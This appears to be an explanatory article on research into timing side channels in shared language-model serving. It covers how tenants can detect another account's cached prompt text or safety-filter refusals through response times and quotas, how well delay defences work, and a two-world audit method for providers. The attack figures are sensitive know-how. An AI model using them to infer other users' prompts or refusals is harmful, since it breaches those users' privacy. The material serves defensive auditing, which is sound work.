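They ran vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, on a single graphics processor. They simulated the other tenants' traffic by replaying the timing and lengths of requests from a 2023 record of real conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

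| Setting | Length of text in tokens | Advantage from one test |
|---|---|---|
| One instance, up to half capacity | 256 to 4,096 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| One instance, three-quarters of capacity | 256 to 4,096 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Four instances, with requests sent to the one holding the text | 1,024 | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Two instances, with requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 | 0.45 |
| Four instances, with requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

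The first row comes from two runs with 37 to 66 trials in each world. An earlier run gave an advantage as low as 0.50 for 256-token texts because of a design fault. The researchers corrected the fault, then repeated the corrected experiment with every parameter fixed in advance, which makes the high figures more convincing.

The response time of the test request itself revealed much less, giving an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity. A defender who measured only that response would have concluded that ordinary traffic hid most of the leak.

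Even with an advantage near one, many positive results can still be wrong if few candidate texts are in the cache. Sun and Xiao estimated that at least 62% of positive results would be correct if one candidate text in 100 were in the cache, and at least 14% if one in 1,000 were.

They did not test a deployed service. Providers normally separate customers' caches, so the result matters most where many people share one account or a provider shares a cache more widely.

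### How much delay would be enough

Making only the test request look like a miss left the listeners with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Using their recordings from an idle machine, Sun and Xiao then added random delays to every reply, drawn from an exponential distribution so that most were short but a few were much longer. The average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time shift before the advantage fell to 0.1. This average ranged from 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the cached text and the sizes of the listeners.

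An observer can do better by looking for the earliest reply instead of averaging. With k listeners on each side of the test, a time shift of Δ and an average delay of μ, the advantage is at least

1 − e^(−kΔ/(2μ)),

provided that the machine's own timing varies very little. The earliest of k delays averages only μ/k, so each extra listener makes the noise less effective. With eight listeners on each side, the average delay has to be at least 38 times the shift to keep the advantage at or below 0.1. For the 1,024-token text that saved 69 milliseconds, this means adding about 2.6 seconds to every reply.

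Other researchers have suggested much shorter delays. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) describes a system that relies mainly on separating caches but can also add timing noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. Sun and Xiao's listeners kept an advantage of at least 0.98 against that noise at up to half capacity. They argue that holding replies until fixed times also has a weakness, because an observer can time a request so that a small shift moves its reply to the previous release time, just as spending credits can push a rounded header to its boundary.

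*Mirage* also describes a delay-based defence, which Sun and Xiao did not test. It waits until a stored text has received many different guesses, then delays the replies so that they take as long as replies for uncached text, while the processor keeps serving other requests at full speed. Unrelated requests behind a cached one would therefore probably still finish early, and a single test could succeed before the delays began. The *Mirage* experiments measured the timing of the guesses' own replies, so they don't show whether this would happen.

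Sun and Xiao also describe a way to hide hits completely on one machine. The service would simulate its queue, counting every hit on another tenant's text as a miss, and release each reply at the simulated time. But the provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to allow extra time in every step that might contain a hit. In one illustration of a busy machine, this extra time cancelled out the saving from a 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurately the provider could predict the work, and then kept growing.

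### A visible benefit is a signal

The same researchers proved that this cost reflects a general limit on shared caches. Suppose k other accounts have sent a text, and Ann benefits because it is in the cache. Let U be a measure of that benefit, such as her average waiting time, and let R be the difference between its highest and lowest possible values. Then

|average U with sharing − average U without sharing| ≤ Rkε.

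The proof removes the shared text from the other accounts one at a time. If no observer has an advantage greater than ε, each removal changes the probability of anything Ann might see by at most ε, so k removals change it by at most kε. The average of a quantity that can vary by at most R therefore changes by at most Rkε.

For example, suppose Ann's program gives up after ten seconds, so R is ten seconds. If three other accounts have sent the text and ε is 0.01, sharing can reduce her average wait by at most 0.3 seconds. If ε is zero, sharing can't reduce her wait at all, and only the provider benefits. But if a thousand accounts have sent the text, the limit at ε = 0.01 is far above ten seconds, so it restricts nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that sharing very common text, such as a popular set of instructions, could help users a lot while revealing little about any one of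 them.

Much the same reasoning applies to a shared quota. Suppose the service refunds credit when the filter refuses Ben's request, and this raises the chance that Ann's next request succeeds from 90% to 95%. If she guesses "refused" whenever her request succeeds, her advantage is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The service can't let her benefit from the refund without also giving her the signal. It can avoid the leak by charging a fixed amount and raising everyone's limit in advance.

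The queue could also reveal a refusal. If the filter stops a request before the model starts, the requests behind it might start sooner, even if the service deducts the same quota for refused and answered requests. It is unclear whether colleagues could detect this in practice, because Sun and Xiao did not study safety filters and a large service spreads requests over many machines.

The measured figures don't apply to quotas, because Ann can choose the text and timing of a cache test but can't choose what Ben sends or when. The theorem also assumes that the content of a reply doesn't affect what people send next, which is false when people retry after a refusal.

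In one respect, an outcome is easier to hide completely in quota deductions than in response times. A provider can only estimate how long skipped work would have taken, but it chooses how much quota to deduct, so it can deduct exactly the same amount for both outcomes.

### Testing a refusal counter in two worlds

Sun and Xiao recommend testing defences against everything tenants can observe. In each trial of their *two-world audit*, they chose the hit world or the miss world at random, used fresh text and made one test.

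A provider could apply the same method to a refusal counter on a private copy of its service:

1. Create an organisation with two test accounts, a sender and an observer, and replay typical traffic from other users.
2. Set the counter to a chosen value.
3. Send a harmless request from the first account, and use a test switch to make the filter accept or refuse it at random.
4. Record everything the observer's account receives, including errors, headers, response times, bills and notices, until any penalty would have ended.
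5. Reset the system and repeat. Use half of the trials to find the best guessing rule and the other half to measure its advantage.

The test switch keeps the request identical in both cases, so only the filter's decision can cause a difference. The starting refusal count matters because a service that suspends accounts at the fifth refusal may reveal the filter's decision when the count is four but not when it is zero. The provider should therefore test every starting count below the threshold, on both quiet and busy accounts.

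The provider can test whether senders can discover their own hidden refusals by using one account for both roles and replacing every reply with the same message. It can also check the audit itself by running trials in which the filter accepts the request in both worlds. An advantage clearly above zero in these trials would suggest a fault in the test.

The provider can apply rounded headers and generic errors to its own existing recordings, as Sun and Xiao did with delays. It has to run new trials for random thresholds, because these change which requests succeed and therefore what happens next. A low result shows only that the guessing rules the provider tried did not work, so it should try several.

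Small leaks take many trials to measure. With n trials in each world, the standard error of the measured advantage is at most √(1/(2n)). A thousand trials in each world give a margin of error of about 0.04, as large as the advantage from one reading on the busy account in the earlier example. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 19,200 trials in each world. If each trial lasted a minute, one copy of the system would take about 27 days to run all the trials, while 30 copies running at once could finish in less than a day.
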